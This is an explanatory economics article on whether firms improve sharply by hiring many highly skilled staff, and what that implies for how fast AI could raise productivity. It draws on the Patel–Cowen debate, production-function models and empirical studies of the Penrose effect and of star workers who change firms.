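# Can a Firm Improve Sharply by Hiring Many Highly Trained Staff? The Evidence, and What It Implies for the Speed of AI Productivity Gains

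## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how quickly advanced artificial intelligence would raise productivity, roughly the amount that people and firms produce from a given quantity of work and equipment. Part of the disagreement involves comparing AI to new hires. Some forecasters treat a capable AI system as an extra worker that a company can copy as often as it likes, and expect output to climb fast once such workers are abundant. Sceptics answer that companies usually lack more than talent. They argue that if a firm hired many brilliant people tomorrow, its customers, regulators, machines and managers would stay the same, and much of the new ability would be wasted. Because this argument is about ordinary firms and people, economists can check it against cases in which firms did gain skilled staff.

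### The exchange between Patel and Cowen

In *Tyler Cowen*, a podcast interview held at the Progress Conference 2024, Dwarkesh Patel put the comparison to Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who expects AI to change the economy slowly. Patel started from a post by Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author on the blog Marginal Revolution, about how few very intelligent workers a country has. Patel reasoned that if one in a thousand of America's about 164 million workers is a genius, there are 164,000 geniuses to share among semiconductors, finance, technology and everything else. (Tabarrok guesses that the country can put perhaps 100,000 such people in jobs that need them, in a passage reprinted in DesPardes' *Bringing more smart people to America*.) Patel then asked whether bottlenecks would really keep your organisation from growing any faster if you had a thousand times more of your best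 colleague or co-founder.

Cowen replied that intelligence matters less than Tabarrok's post implies. He said that very successful people are at eight or nine out of ten in a whole range of traits, off the scale in one, and also determined. Intelligence is one of these traits. The combination is scarce, and it must then interact with the rest of the world. His example was a university committee planning its use of AI. He had made the more general argument a few minutes earlier. Suppose production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes plentiful. The other four then constrain output more tightly, each of them becomes more valuable at the margin, and additional intelligence becomes less valuable.

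Patel's question assumed a thousand more of the *best colleague*, who already has the whole bundle of traits, so the point about bundles does not fully answer it. The point does cast doubt on whether AI would be like that colleague. Patel answered that AI systems would have the other traits too. He said they would be conscientious, work around the clock and write the best report the US drug regulator, the FDA, had ever seen. Cowen granted the intelligence and the conscientiousness, which left him with the argument about other inputs. He named regulation, energy supply and, above all, people who will not want the changes. His example was clean water in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people still lack a reliable supply even though the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

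### The inference in steps

Written out, the sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. Sufficiently advanced AI resembles a large supply of skilled staff.
2. A firm that gains a large supply of skilled staff becomes more productive only slowly, because other things hold it back.
3. So a firm that gains AI will become more productive only slowly.
4. So AI will raise the productivity of the whole economy only slowly.

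Nobody in the exchange states all four steps, and Cowen does not accept the first as it stands. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) describes AI as partly an increase in labour supply, partly an increase in capital and partly something else. He prefers to picture it as science-fiction technology that has landed in the backyard and that people must learn to combine with everything they already do. He also has reasons to expect a slow take-off that do not depend on hiring, such as the example of electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years to spread. Showing that step 2 is false would therefore remove only one of his reasons.

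Patel (2025) later reversed the comparison in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, arguing that AI that really was like a person on a server would be easier to bring into a firm than any recruit. It could read the company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring a person risks a costly mistake because good and bad candidates are hard to tell apart beforehand, but a second copy of a proven model carries no such risk. Companies still hire people all the time, so Patel concludes that if they were slow to give the same work to AI, the models of that date lacked abilities that people have. On this view, the gains are indeed slow, but step 1 is wrong, at least for now.

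Patel borrows part of the argument from Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately, and adds that advanced AI will be able to do the same. Byrnes has in mind AI that can found companies, do research and pick up new skills as an ambitious adult does. His *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* holds that such a system has more in common with labour than with capital. The immigrant comparison assumes that skilled newcomers become useful at once, which is a factual claim about people and is hard to reconcile with step 2. Patel's own description of hiring is less optimistic. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic, he said employers commonly report that a recruit was not much use for the first few months and became very valuable later.

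Amodei does not attribute all of the delay to missing abilities. He described uptake as "extremely fast, but not instant". A large customer's lawyers and security staff have to approve a product, and then the customer's leaders have to explain to people two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees with him and suggests imagining that no new frontier model ever appeared after today. If missing abilities explained the whole delay, the value firms get from AI should then stay near today's level. Anyone who expects firms to keep finding uses for the existing models for years must therefore accept that some of the delay comes from the users.

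Most of the evidence about people bears on step 2. Some governments allot work visas by lottery, so chance decides which firms get the foreign specialists they applied for, and economists can compare the winners with the losers. In other studies, researchers have sent outside experts to some firms and not to others. Evidence also comes from company records of what happened after firms hired elite graduates or paid for consultants, and from occasional cases in which a whole group of experts arrived or left at once. Economists can use models to work out which results to expect if other inputs are hard to replace, but the models cannot establish how hard those inputs are to replace.

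Step 1 requires comparing an AI system at work in a firm with a person in the same role, including what each costs, how much supervision each needs and whether each learns on the job. Productivity records from firms that already use AI are direct evidence on step 3, but only for the systems those firms had at the time. Step 4 depends on how gains spread from one firm to another. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that the problem lies in how innovations spread, or fail to spread, through the economy. It cites research suggesting that there are fewer fast-growing firms than before and that a firm with a successful new product now adds fewer jobs. If that is right, growth forecasts have to account for how gains spread as well as how large they are.

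### Productivity, complements and bottlenecks

*Labour productivity* is value added per worker or per hour worked, where value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs. If a bakery with five workers sells $400,000 of bread a year and spends $150,000 on flour, power and packaging, its value added is $250,000, or $50,000 per worker.

*Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the part of output that the measured quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Economists often write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is the weight on capital, commonly about a third. A is TFP, which they calculate from the other values. If the bakery rearranges its night shift so that the oven never stands idle, and value added rises 10% with the same five people and oven, TFP has risen 10%. If the bakery had bought a second oven instead, labour productivity might have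 risen just as much, but the formula would attribute part of the gain to capital.

Skilled hires make TFP hard to interpret. If the bakery replaces an average baker with an excellent one, a researcher who measures labour by headcount will record no change in L and attribute the extra bread to higher TFP. A researcher who uses the wage bill will count the excellent baker's higher pay as more labour, and may record no TFP gain.

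Two inputs are *complements* if having more of one makes the other more useful, as with bakers and ovens. A *bottleneck* is an input or step whose scarcity limits output even when everything else is plentiful. If a bakery's only oven is full all night, hiring another baker adds no bread, even if that baker is highly skilled. Cowen's argument about the five inputs needs only complements. It implies that each further increase in intelligence is worth less than the last, which is a weaker claim than that the next increase is worth nothing.

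The last distinction, between a *level gain* and a *growth rate*, matters most for step 4. A level gain is a one-off rise in productivity, and it adds to the yearly growth rate only while it is spreading. The new night shift raises the bakery's output by 10% once. Output grows faster in the months when the staff are learning the routine, then grows at its old rate from a higher base. To grow by an extra 10% every year, the bakery would have to find another improvement of that size every year.

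### A yardstick for "sharply"

In this reference, a firm improves sharply if its labour productivity is at least 20% higher within two years than it would have been without the new staff. For the bakery, this means at least $60,000 per worker where it would otherwise have had $50,000. Two years gives recruits time to arrive and settle in. The 20% threshold is this reference's own judgement, and a reader who prefers 10% or 50% can apply that to the same results.

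This is a far lower bar than the "explosive" growth that Patel asked Cowen about, which meant 20% or more a year across the whole economy. A rise of 20% over two years is about 9.5% a year, in one firm, and it may then stop. Even if every firm in a country achieved this, national growth might rise only slightly if the firms did so at different times. Cowen's rough figure is that the slow half of the economy (government, health care, education and nonprofits) could go thirty years without using AI well. If the firms' 20% gains were spread evenly over thirty years, they would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, which is close to Cowen's own guess for AI. Step 2 could therefore be false at every firm and the conclusion in step 4 could still be true.

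A result is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people the firm added relative to its size. Suppose a firm of 500 people gains five engineers by chance and its labour productivity rises 1%. That is far short of the yardstick, but the firm's staff also grew by only 1%, so each engineer must have added about twice what an average colleague does. Patel asked about a thousandfold increase, which no ordinary firm receives overnight, so answering him from the record means extrapolating a long way from small additions. Cowen's argument gives a reason to expect the gain per recruit to shrink as the number of recruits grows.

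Comparing recruits with AI can also mislead because a recruit adds to the number of workers that value added is divided by, and an AI service does not. Suppose the bakery's fifth worker, who keeps the books, leaves, and the owner pays $10,000 a year for AI bookkeeping instead. Value added falls to $240,000, but the four remaining people produce $60,000 each, so the bakery meets the yardstick without baking any more bread. The saving is real, but cutting a worker is different from finding good uses for more workers.

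### Growing, producing more per worker, and inventing

Patel asked whether the organisation would *grow* any faster. A firm can grow without becoming more productive. If the bakery opens a second shop with five more workers who also produce $50,000 each, it doubles in size but its labour productivity stays the same. It may only have taken customers from the bakery across the street, in which case the town eats no more bread than before.

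Invention is also separate from productivity. A recruit might develop a loaf that keeps for two weeks, but the bakery might earn nothing from it for years. Cowen argues that even if AI produced good pharmaceutical ideas at ten times the present rate, the pace of drug approval would still limit how many new drugs reached patients. Researchers tend to measure invention by patents or new products, size by sales or headcount, and productivity by value added per worker, and they often have data on only one of these. More patents or staff may benefit a firm, but only higher value added per worker counts towards the 20%.

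Two more of Cowen's claims remain to be tested. He told Patel that the return to IQ in wages is "amazingly low", and in the 2025 essay he called the link "quite modest" and concluded that more intelligence in the system would not raise productivity dramatically. If the weakest performer sets the result, he argued, this holds even for intelligence beyond the human range. He gave no figures on either occasion. His inference also assumes that pay reflects contribution. If an engineer makes forty colleagues better at their jobs and her employer keeps most of the proceeds, her salary will understate her effect, and one would have to look for it in the firm's accounts.

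The other claim is that shrinking harms an organisation more than growing helps it. Cowen said that companies and nonprofits that shrink too far often collapse, but that enlarging them does not necessarily increase their results in proportion. He offered this as a lesson from macroeconomics and cited no cases. An organisation that triples both its staff and its output has the same labour productivity as before, so if output less than triples, labour productivity falls. A firm that expands in this way can improve sharply only if the new staff are much better than the existing staff, or make them better.

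## What economic models predict when skilled labour becomes plentiful

Cowen's example of five inputs shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which depends on how well skilled labour can substitute for the inputs that stay scarce. In the bakery whose only oven is full all night, skilled labour cannot substitute for the oven at all.

### The constant-elasticity production function

Let S be the amount of skilled work a firm uses and B everything else, such as machines, materials, permits and the time of other staff. A standard formula for output Y is

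Y = (aS^r + (1−a)B^r)^(1/r)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on skilled work. The number r determines the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another and equals 1/(1−r). An elasticity of 0.5 means that if skilled work becomes 1% cheaper relative to everything else, a firm that minimises its costs will use 0.5% more of it relative to everything else. At zero, neither input can replace the other at all. The formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however much skill the firm has.

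When a is 0.5 and both inputs are 1, output is also 1. The following results are for raising S to 10 while B stays at 1. If the inputs are perfect substitutes (r = 1), output is the average of 10 and 1, or 5.5. At an elasticity of 1, where r approaches zero, the formula becomes √(SB) and output is about 3.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Raising S further shrinks only the 0.05, so output can never exceed 2. If the inputs cannot replace each other, output equals the smaller of the two and stays at 1.

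| Elasticity of substitution | Output if S rises 10% | If S doubles | If S rises tenfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1.050 | 1.50 | 5.50 | none |
| 1 | 1.049 | 1.41 | 3.16 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.048 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.044 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding 10% more skilled work raises output by between 4.4% and 5% in every row except the last. A researcher studying such an increase would have to measure output to within a fraction of a percent to distinguish an elasticity of 0.2 from perfect substitution. Yet the two cases differ enormously once S rises tenfold, so evidence from modest hiring cannot settle Patel's question.

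The elasticity of 0.2 comes from research on automation in the American economy. Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for any elasticity below one between the tasks that make up production. They set this elasticity at 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post. With a at 0.5, that value would cap a firm's gain at 19%, just short of the 20% yardstick, no matter how many skilled workers it hired. But their figure is for tasks across an economy, not for skilled work and everything else in one firm, so it can't be applied directly to a firm. Bayesian Investor objects that the model assumes a fixed set of tasks.

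The formula also quantifies Cowen's claim that other inputs become more valuable as intelligence becomes less so. At an elasticity of 0.5, after the tenfold increase, one more unit of skilled work adds about a thirtieth of what it added at the start, while one more unit of everything else (B) adds 3.3 times as much as before. The firm therefore has a strong reason to buy more of everything else, and if it doubles B, output rises from 1.8 to 3.3. The ceiling of 2 applies only while B is fixed, which might be a few months for an oven and many years for a planning rule.

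Hiring skilled staff raises output per worker less than it raises output, because it also raises headcount. Suppose B consists of ten ordinary employees and S of ten skilled ones. Increasing the skilled staff tenfold raises the headcount from 20 to 110, a factor of 5.5. Output per worker then stays the same if the two groups are perfect substitutes, and falls at any lower elasticity of substitution. If instead the ten skilled employees each became ten times as productive, or the extra skill came from AI that isn't counted as staff, output per worker would rise by the same proportion as output, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

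Perhaps the most serious objection to using the formula this way is that skilled people also change how a firm uses everything else. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs write output as Y = A(I) × F(K, L, I), where K is capital, L is labour and I is intelligence. Intelligence appears twice because it can serve as an ordinary input or raise A, the firm's total factor productivity. If the recruits in the example also get 20% more out of B, output at an elasticity of 0.5 reaches 2.14, above the supposed ceiling. The size of the gain therefore depends partly on whether recruits do more of the existing work or improve how the firm works.

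### O-ring and weakest-link production

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, treats skill as reliability, whereas the formula treats it as a quantity. The term "O-ring" refers to the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A firm makes its product in n tasks, and the quality q of each task is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker has done it. A q of 0.95 may describe someone who ruins one item in twenty, or someone who always reduces the value by 5%. With capital and scale held fixed, output is proportional to the qualities multiplied together, q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, notes that nobody wants a cook who follows most of the recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

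Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Under this assumption, a firm with many brilliant recruits can use them only to take over tasks from weaker workers or to staff a second copy of the whole process, which needs somebody for every task.

In his 2025 essay, Cowen describes the O-ring model as one in which, in some settings, the worst performer sets the overall level of productivity. That describes a different model, usually called a weakest-link model, in which output equals the lowest quality among the tasks. Suppose a process has ten tasks, nine with a quality of 0.90 and one with a quality of 0.50, and excellent recruits raise the nine to 0.99. In Kremer's O-ring model, output rises from 0.194 to 0.457 of its maximum, or about 2.4-fold. In the weakest-link model, output stays at 0.50. In the terms of the table above, the elasticity between qualities is 1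 in Kremer's model and zero in the weakest-link model.

Kremer's model can predict larger losses than a weakest-link model. In his example, quality halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, and production falls by 75%. A weakest-link firm whose tasks all started at equal quality would lose only 50%. Both models predict zero output when a task fails completely, as when a regulator rejects a drug and it earns nothing, however good the chemistry.

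Cowen's example is basketball, where the worst defender matters most because the other team can keep attacking him. A company defending its computers against hackers is in a similar position. It is less clear that this applies to a company designing a pump, because no rival chooses which part of the design to test.

Part of Cowen's conclusion still holds after the correction. Raising the one bad task from 0.5 to 0.99 would nearly double output, while raising any one of the others from 0.90 to 0.99 would add only 10%. There is also little left to gain once nine tasks are at 0.99, since making all nine perfect would add less than 10%. Cowen expects that people working with later AI models will hardly notice how much better they are. He might be right about such a firm, though the reason would be that its tasks are already close to perfect.

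Kremer also describes a way past that limit. When firms can choose their technology, those with more reliable workers choose products with more tasks. Workers with a quality of 0.90 preserve 35% of the value of a ten-task product, and workers with a quality of 0.99 preserve 37% of the value of a hundred-task product. A bicycle maker with much better staff might therefore gain little from making better bicycles but a lot from switching to cars, and the switch would take years.

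There are also settings where the best performer matters most. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models an economy with weak links in production and consumers who switch easily between products. In that model, a country's output depends disproportionately on its most productive activities. Something similar may hold inside a firm that asks ten engineers for a design and builds only the best one.

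In Kremer's model, a good worker adds more where the colleagues are good. Raising the tenth task from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.19 of the maximum output when the other nine are at 0.90, and 0.45 when they are at 0.99. The best-staffed firms therefore bid most for good recruits, and skilled people end up working together. As a result, a simple comparison of firms with many and few skilled staff would credit each recruit with part of what their colleagues contribute. Kremer supports the model with patterns that fit it, such as the higher pay of secretaries at investment banks than at retail banks. But he grants that each pattern could have other causes, and none of the patterns measures how much a given firm gains from a given hire.

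*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) keeps the assumption that the qualities of tasks multiply, and adds a worker whose time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. In a made-up example, a worker who splits the day between two tasks achieves a quality of 0.6 in each, so output is 0.36. With the whole day for one task, the worker would achieve 0.8. A machine that does the other task at 0.6 therefore raises output to 0.48, a gain of a third. Even a machine with a quality of 0.5 would raise output to 0.40, so it would be worth using if it cost little. This counts against Cowen's expectation that AI will make the humans only somewhat better, at least in jobs where people are short of time rather than ability.

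The same mechanism makes gains uneven over time. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may adopt tools in bundles even if the tools improve smoothly. A firm could see no gain for several years and then a sudden one.

### Knowledge hierarchies

Experts also have limited time, and firms organise themselves around that limit. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, assumes that it is costly to find out who can solve a given problem. He shows that it is then natural for production workers to learn the common or easy problems and for specialists to handle the exceptional or harder ones. In such a firm, an expert's value depends on how many unsolved problems reach her.

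*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a version simple enough to calculate with. Each worker attempts one job per period and can solve a share z of the problems that come up. Each request for help takes a fraction h of the expert's period, whether or not she knows the answer. An expert can therefore help n workers, where h × n × (1−z) = 1.

If workers can solve 80% of problems themselves and each request for help takes a tenth of an expert's time, one expert can support 50 workers. Without her, they complete 40 jobs. If she can solve 95% of all problems, they complete 47.5 with her help. She therefore adds 7.5 jobs, compared with the 0.95 she would complete working alone. Hiring her increases headcount by 2% and output per person by 16%, which is close to a sharp improvement from a single hire. A second, equally good expert would have no questions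 to answer, because the first already handles them all. She could only take on a job herself, which would add 0.95 jobs and leave output per person about the same.

In this model, one expert can transform a team, but a hundred experts on the same team can be mostly idle. A firm with many experts needs more workers to bring them problems. Training the workers also reduces the need for experts. If the 50 workers learn to solve 90% of problems, half of the expert's time becomes free, and the firm needs another 50 workers to fill it.

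AI could supply those workers. Ide and Talamàs model AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can either do the jobs or answer the questions. The paper concentrates on the case in which computing power is so abundant that some agents work without a human. Competition then pushes the rent for an agent to the value of what it produces alone. If the expert helps 50 agents that can each solve 80% of problems, together they complete 47.5 jobs. Renting the agents costs the equivalent of 40 jobs, so the expert adds value equal to 7.5 jobs, compared with the 0.95 the expert would have completed alone.

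That is nearly an eightfold gain in labour productivity, but the model's assumptions leave out most of the constraints Cowen named. Labour and knowledge are the only inputs, and there is always more work than humans and AI together can do, so a firm never runs short of customers, electricity or permits. The model shows how AI might ease a shortage of expert time if nothing else were scarce.

The model also applies to Patel's thousand copies of the best colleague. In it, a firm never uses AI both to do the jobs and to answer the questions, because an agent cannot solve a problem that an identical agent has failed to solve. A thousand copies can do a thousand jobs side by side, but none of them can act as the expert for the rest. If firms can use AI only as an adviser, the least knowledgeable people gain most and total output is lower than with autonomous agents.

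Ide and Talamàs rank all knowledge on one scale, so whoever has more can solve every problem that the other can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. When people and machines have different kinds of knowledge, each can solve some problems that the other can't, and the outcome depends on which of them tries first and whether the firm can combine their knowledge.

### How much faster a project can go

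The same reasoning applies to the duration of a single project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 on skilled work and 60 on deliveries, tests and approvals. If the skilled work became instantaneous, the project would take 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67 times (100/60). If the skilled work became ten times faster, the project would take 64 days, a speed-up of 1.56 times, which is already most of the possible gain. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law, and it is equivalent to the constant-elasticity formula with an elasticity of 0.5 and a = 0.4.

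A speed-up of 1.67 is well above the 20% yardstick. Eliminating the time spent on skilled work would make a project 20% faster if that work took up just a sixth of the project's duration, provided everything else had to wait for it. If half of the 40 days of design work ran alongside a delivery that would take just as long anyway, removing all the design work would shorten the project by 20 days rather than 40.

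The limit applies to how soon a firm can finish one project, but a firm can often run several at once. With ten times the skilled staff, it could start ten projects at once, each taking the full 100 days, and complete ten times as many in a year, but only if it also had ten times as many test rigs, approvals and customers. A firm waiting for a regulator on one product can still work on another, so long waits harm a firm with many products less than they harm one with a single drug in trials.

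In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses Amodei's remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. By the calculation above, a worker could then handle ten times as many cases. Gans points out that lawyers might instead find there is less legal work to do, and firms might use the same speed-up to cut staff.

### What the models leave to measurement

These models need an estimate of the elasticity of substitution to make a numerical prediction for a real firm, and small additions of staff reveal little about that elasticity. Large, sudden changes in the size of a firm's skilled workforce would be far more informative, but they are rare. The elasticity probably also depends on how much time the firm has to adjust, because a factory that hires engineers must work with its existing machines in the first month but can buy different ones within three years.

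The share of skilled work, *a*, matters as much as the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited skill raises output by at most 25% if *a* is 0.2, and fivefold if *a* is 0.8. Payroll records give the right value of *a* only if pay matches contribution. The share of working time could be used instead, but it can differ a good deal from the share of pay. "Everything else" also includes some skilled work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. The weight on what remains scarce may therefore lie in a few decisions that payrolls don't list separately.

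Whether firms can rearrange tasks is the hardest to measure, and it could change the other two. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026), firms gain from AI because they can choose who does each step, even though production needs every step in fixed proportions, which resembles the bottom row of the table. AI can run several neighbouring steps as a chain, and a firm may benefit from giving it a step that a person does better if this keeps the chain unbroken. Two firms with the same number of steps suited to AI can therefore gain very different amounts if those steps are adjacent in one firm and scattered in the other. Better AI can also lower the return for a while before raising it. In the data the paper examines, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, as the model predicts.

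The gains also depend on where in the production process a firm puts its new talent. Chatterji and colleagues expect larger gains near the end, where fewer later steps can hold up the work. Kremer reaches a similar result for a different reason. When workers can detect mistakes between stages, the most skilled belong in the last stages, because a mistake there destroys more valuable work.

Firms may put off redrawing jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that firms usually save little by adjusting the boundaries between jobs when technology changes smoothly, and that reorganisation comes in jumps when the number of distinct jobs changes. Chatterji and colleagues add that building new ways of working takes people away from current production, so output may fall at first, and that managers' time is limited. Reorganising is harder for an established firm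 with long chains of dependent processes than for a new firm that can design its processes around the new staff. If so, firms that hire brilliant people into existing jobs may not show the largest gains.

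## How quickly a firm can absorb new people

A recruit who will eventually be excellent can lower a firm's output per head at first. Newcomers have to learn how the firm works, and the people who can teach them usually have other important work. The constant-elasticity formula omits this initial loss of output because it treats skilled staff as fully useful from the first day. If the loss is large, it supports the sceptics' claim that a firm improves only slowly after hiring many skilled people.

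### Penrose's argument

The economist Edith Penrose gave the best-known account of this cost in her 1959 book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm*. *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* (Mahoney, 2009) and *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) set out her reasoning in four steps.

1. Managers who know the firm have to plan each expansion and carry it out. The firm's way of making decisions is too complicated to write down as a blueprint for outsiders.
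2. A firm cannot buy such managers ready-made. Penrose described a firm as "a collection of individuals who have experience working together", and nobody outside the firm has that experience.
3. The existing managers therefore have to train the newcomers, largely face to face. Their plans also determine which projects the newcomers can learn from.
4. Rapid expansion uses up the managers' time. The firm runs less efficiently and trains fewer new managers, so it has less capacity to expand in the next period.

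The resulting prediction, which economists call the *Penrose effect*, is that fast growth in one period slows growth in the next because the expansion ties up experienced managers.

Penrose's argument implies a limit on how fast a firm can grow, but not on how large it can become. Managers regain time as newcomers learn and recurring problems become routine, and Penrose thought this spare time gave firms a reason to expand again. On her account, a firm might eventually absorb a thousand people as good as Patel's best colleague, but only a limited number each year.

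### An invented example

Suppose a firm has 100 experienced staff who each produce one unit a year, and it hires 100 newcomers. In the first year, each newcomer produces half a unit and takes up a fifth of one colleague's time. The newcomers add 50 units and their colleagues produce 20 fewer, so output rises by 30%, from 100 units to 130. Because the number of staff has doubled, output per head falls by 35%, from 1 unit to 0.65.

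Suppose everybody is fully trained by the second year. If the newcomers are only as good as the existing staff, output per head returns to 1 and the firm is twice as big. To meet the 20% yardstick, each newcomer would have to produce 1.4 units. A firm that hired ten such people instead of 100 would lose only about 6% of its output per head in the first year, but gain less than 4% in the second.

In this example any colleague can train a newcomer, but in Penrose's account only managers can, and they are scarcer. If only ten of the 100 staff know the firm well enough to train others, and each newcomer needs a fifth of a manager's year, 50 newcomers would occupy all ten managers full time. Hiring 100 would leave half of them untrained, however much the firm paid. The managers would also have no time to plan the following year's expansion.

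### Tests of the Penrose effect

Most tests compare a firm's growth in number of employees in one period with its growth in the next. Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, followed 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. They separated organic growth, in which a firm hires people itself, from acquisitive growth, in which it gains staff by buying another firm. Past acquisitions increased later organic growth, but past organic growth held it back. An extra 10 percentage points of organic growth in one year went with about one point less in the next.

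Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the analysis on 144,705 Dutch firms between 2011 and 2019 and found a much larger effect. An extra 10 points of organic growth in one year went with 4.4 points less the next. The reduction was about 5 points for small firms and 3 for large ones. Even so, a firm that hired in a burst kept more than half of the extra growth a year later. And 16,203 of the firms increased their staff or sales by an average of at least 20% a year for three years, so the limit on how fast firms can grow is not always tight.

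The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. An earlier version of the Swedish study, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007), used 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade. When the analysis included only years in which a firm was growing, an extra 10 points of growth went with about 7 points less the next year. When years of shrinkage were included, the estimate was similar but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Using only the growing years also selects on growth, the outcome the study is meant to explain.

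The Dutch estimate has a different weakness. It compares each year with the same firm's average, which is based on only about four observations. One very good year raises that average and leaves the other years below it, which can produce a negative estimate even if growth varies at random. The studies agree on the direction, but their estimates range from 1 to 7 points, which makes them a poor basis for predicting what a particular firm could absorb.

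It is also unclear how much of the slowdown comes from a shortage of managers, since a firm that has run out of customers will slow down even if it can train newcomers instantly. Penrose was writing about manufacturers in the 1950s and assumed opportunities to grow were unlimited. Lockett and colleagues argue that firms take the easiest opportunities first and then must look further afield, and they doubt that the difficulty of absorbing people can explain their result alone. They cite the economist Paul Geroski, who thought company growth rates showed little sign of this difficulty.

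None of these studies reports value added per worker, so they do not show the fall in output per head in the invented example. Even if Penrose were right, such a fall might not appear in the data. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005) notes that firms with foresight will typically slow their own growth, because keeping up the pace would make them inefficient. Researchers would then observe slower hiring and no drop in productivity.

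Acquisitions are another test of the argument, because the people in an acquired firm already know each other and bring their own managers. In Sweden, an extra 10 points of acquisitive growth raised later organic growth by 0.84 points. In the Netherlands, it lowered organic growth by 0.09 points in the first year. The benefit there came only from acquisitions made two to four years earlier, and totalled about 0.2 points. Profits did not benefit until the fourth year. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues think the Dutch firms, which typically had about 13 employees against 42 in the Swedish sample, had less practice at integrating acquisitions. If so, even a team whose members already work well together takes work to integrate.

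### When the effect is weak

Japanese manufacturers that opened American operations between 1978 and 1990 had to staff them almost from nothing. Tan and Mahoney studied 118 of these operations, opened by 92 firms. Employment grew by an average of 186% between the first and fourth years and by 47% between the fourth and seventh. But the operations that grew faster in the first period did not grow more slowly in the second. The correlation between growth in the two periods was slightly positive, at 0.17, and could be due to chance.

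The Penrose effect appeared only in some conditions. Faster early growth was followed by slower later growth where the parent company had sent few expatriates relative to the size of its first American operation, and where the local industry's sales were hard to predict. Where there were many expatriates, faster early growth was followed by faster later growth. This fits the theory, because expatriates are experienced people who can train others. Parent companies that had been in business longer at home also sustained growth better, perhaps because they had better routines to pass on. Experience in other foreign countries made no clear difference.

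The evidence is thin, though. Missing data reduced the sample from 324 investments to 118, and the result for expatriates weakened when the analysis included all the conditions together. Companies also chose how many expatriates to send, and might have sent more to the operations they expected to do well.

Other studies have found similar results. The 2005 paper found that early growth slowed later growth in industries with much tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to write down), global operations and strong unions. Tan and Mahoney also cite two studies in which American firms that franchised their outlets grew faster than firms that ran their own, since franchisees do much of the managing. They describe the earlier evidence for the Penrose effect overall as "supportive, but not robust". The effect seems strongest when newcomers must learn a lot that only insiders can teach, and weak when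 the firm has plenty of teachers or needs few.

### Why skill does not fully move with the person

Training matters partly because skilled hires may not perform as well at a new firm as they did at their old one. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) tested this on stock analysts at American investment banks. *Institutional Investor* magazine ranks analysts each year by polling the investors who use their research, so their standing can be tracked when they change employers. Star analysts who moved did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004), an article from the same research project, covered 1,052 stars at 78 banks between 1988 and 1996 and put the average fall in performance at about 20%.

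The fall was largest for analysts who moved to a weaker bank and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable banks did worse for two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or who took teammates with them, showed no significant decline. An analyst relies on junior colleagues, a sales force and the bank's contacts, and loses all of these by moving alone. Some of the movers may have been about to decline anyway, and investors' votes partly reflect the bank's reputation, but neither easily explains why those who moved with teammates did better.

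Surgeons allow a tighter comparison because many operate at several hospitals during the same period. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) uses records of 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals, and measures performance by patient deaths, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, but not significantly with the number done elsewhere. An improvement in general skill would have helped at every hospital, so the surgeons must have gained something specific to each one, such as familiarity with its nurses, anaesthetists and equipment. However, surgeons were not assigned to hospitals at random, and a hospital where a surgeon already did well may have sent that surgeon more patients.

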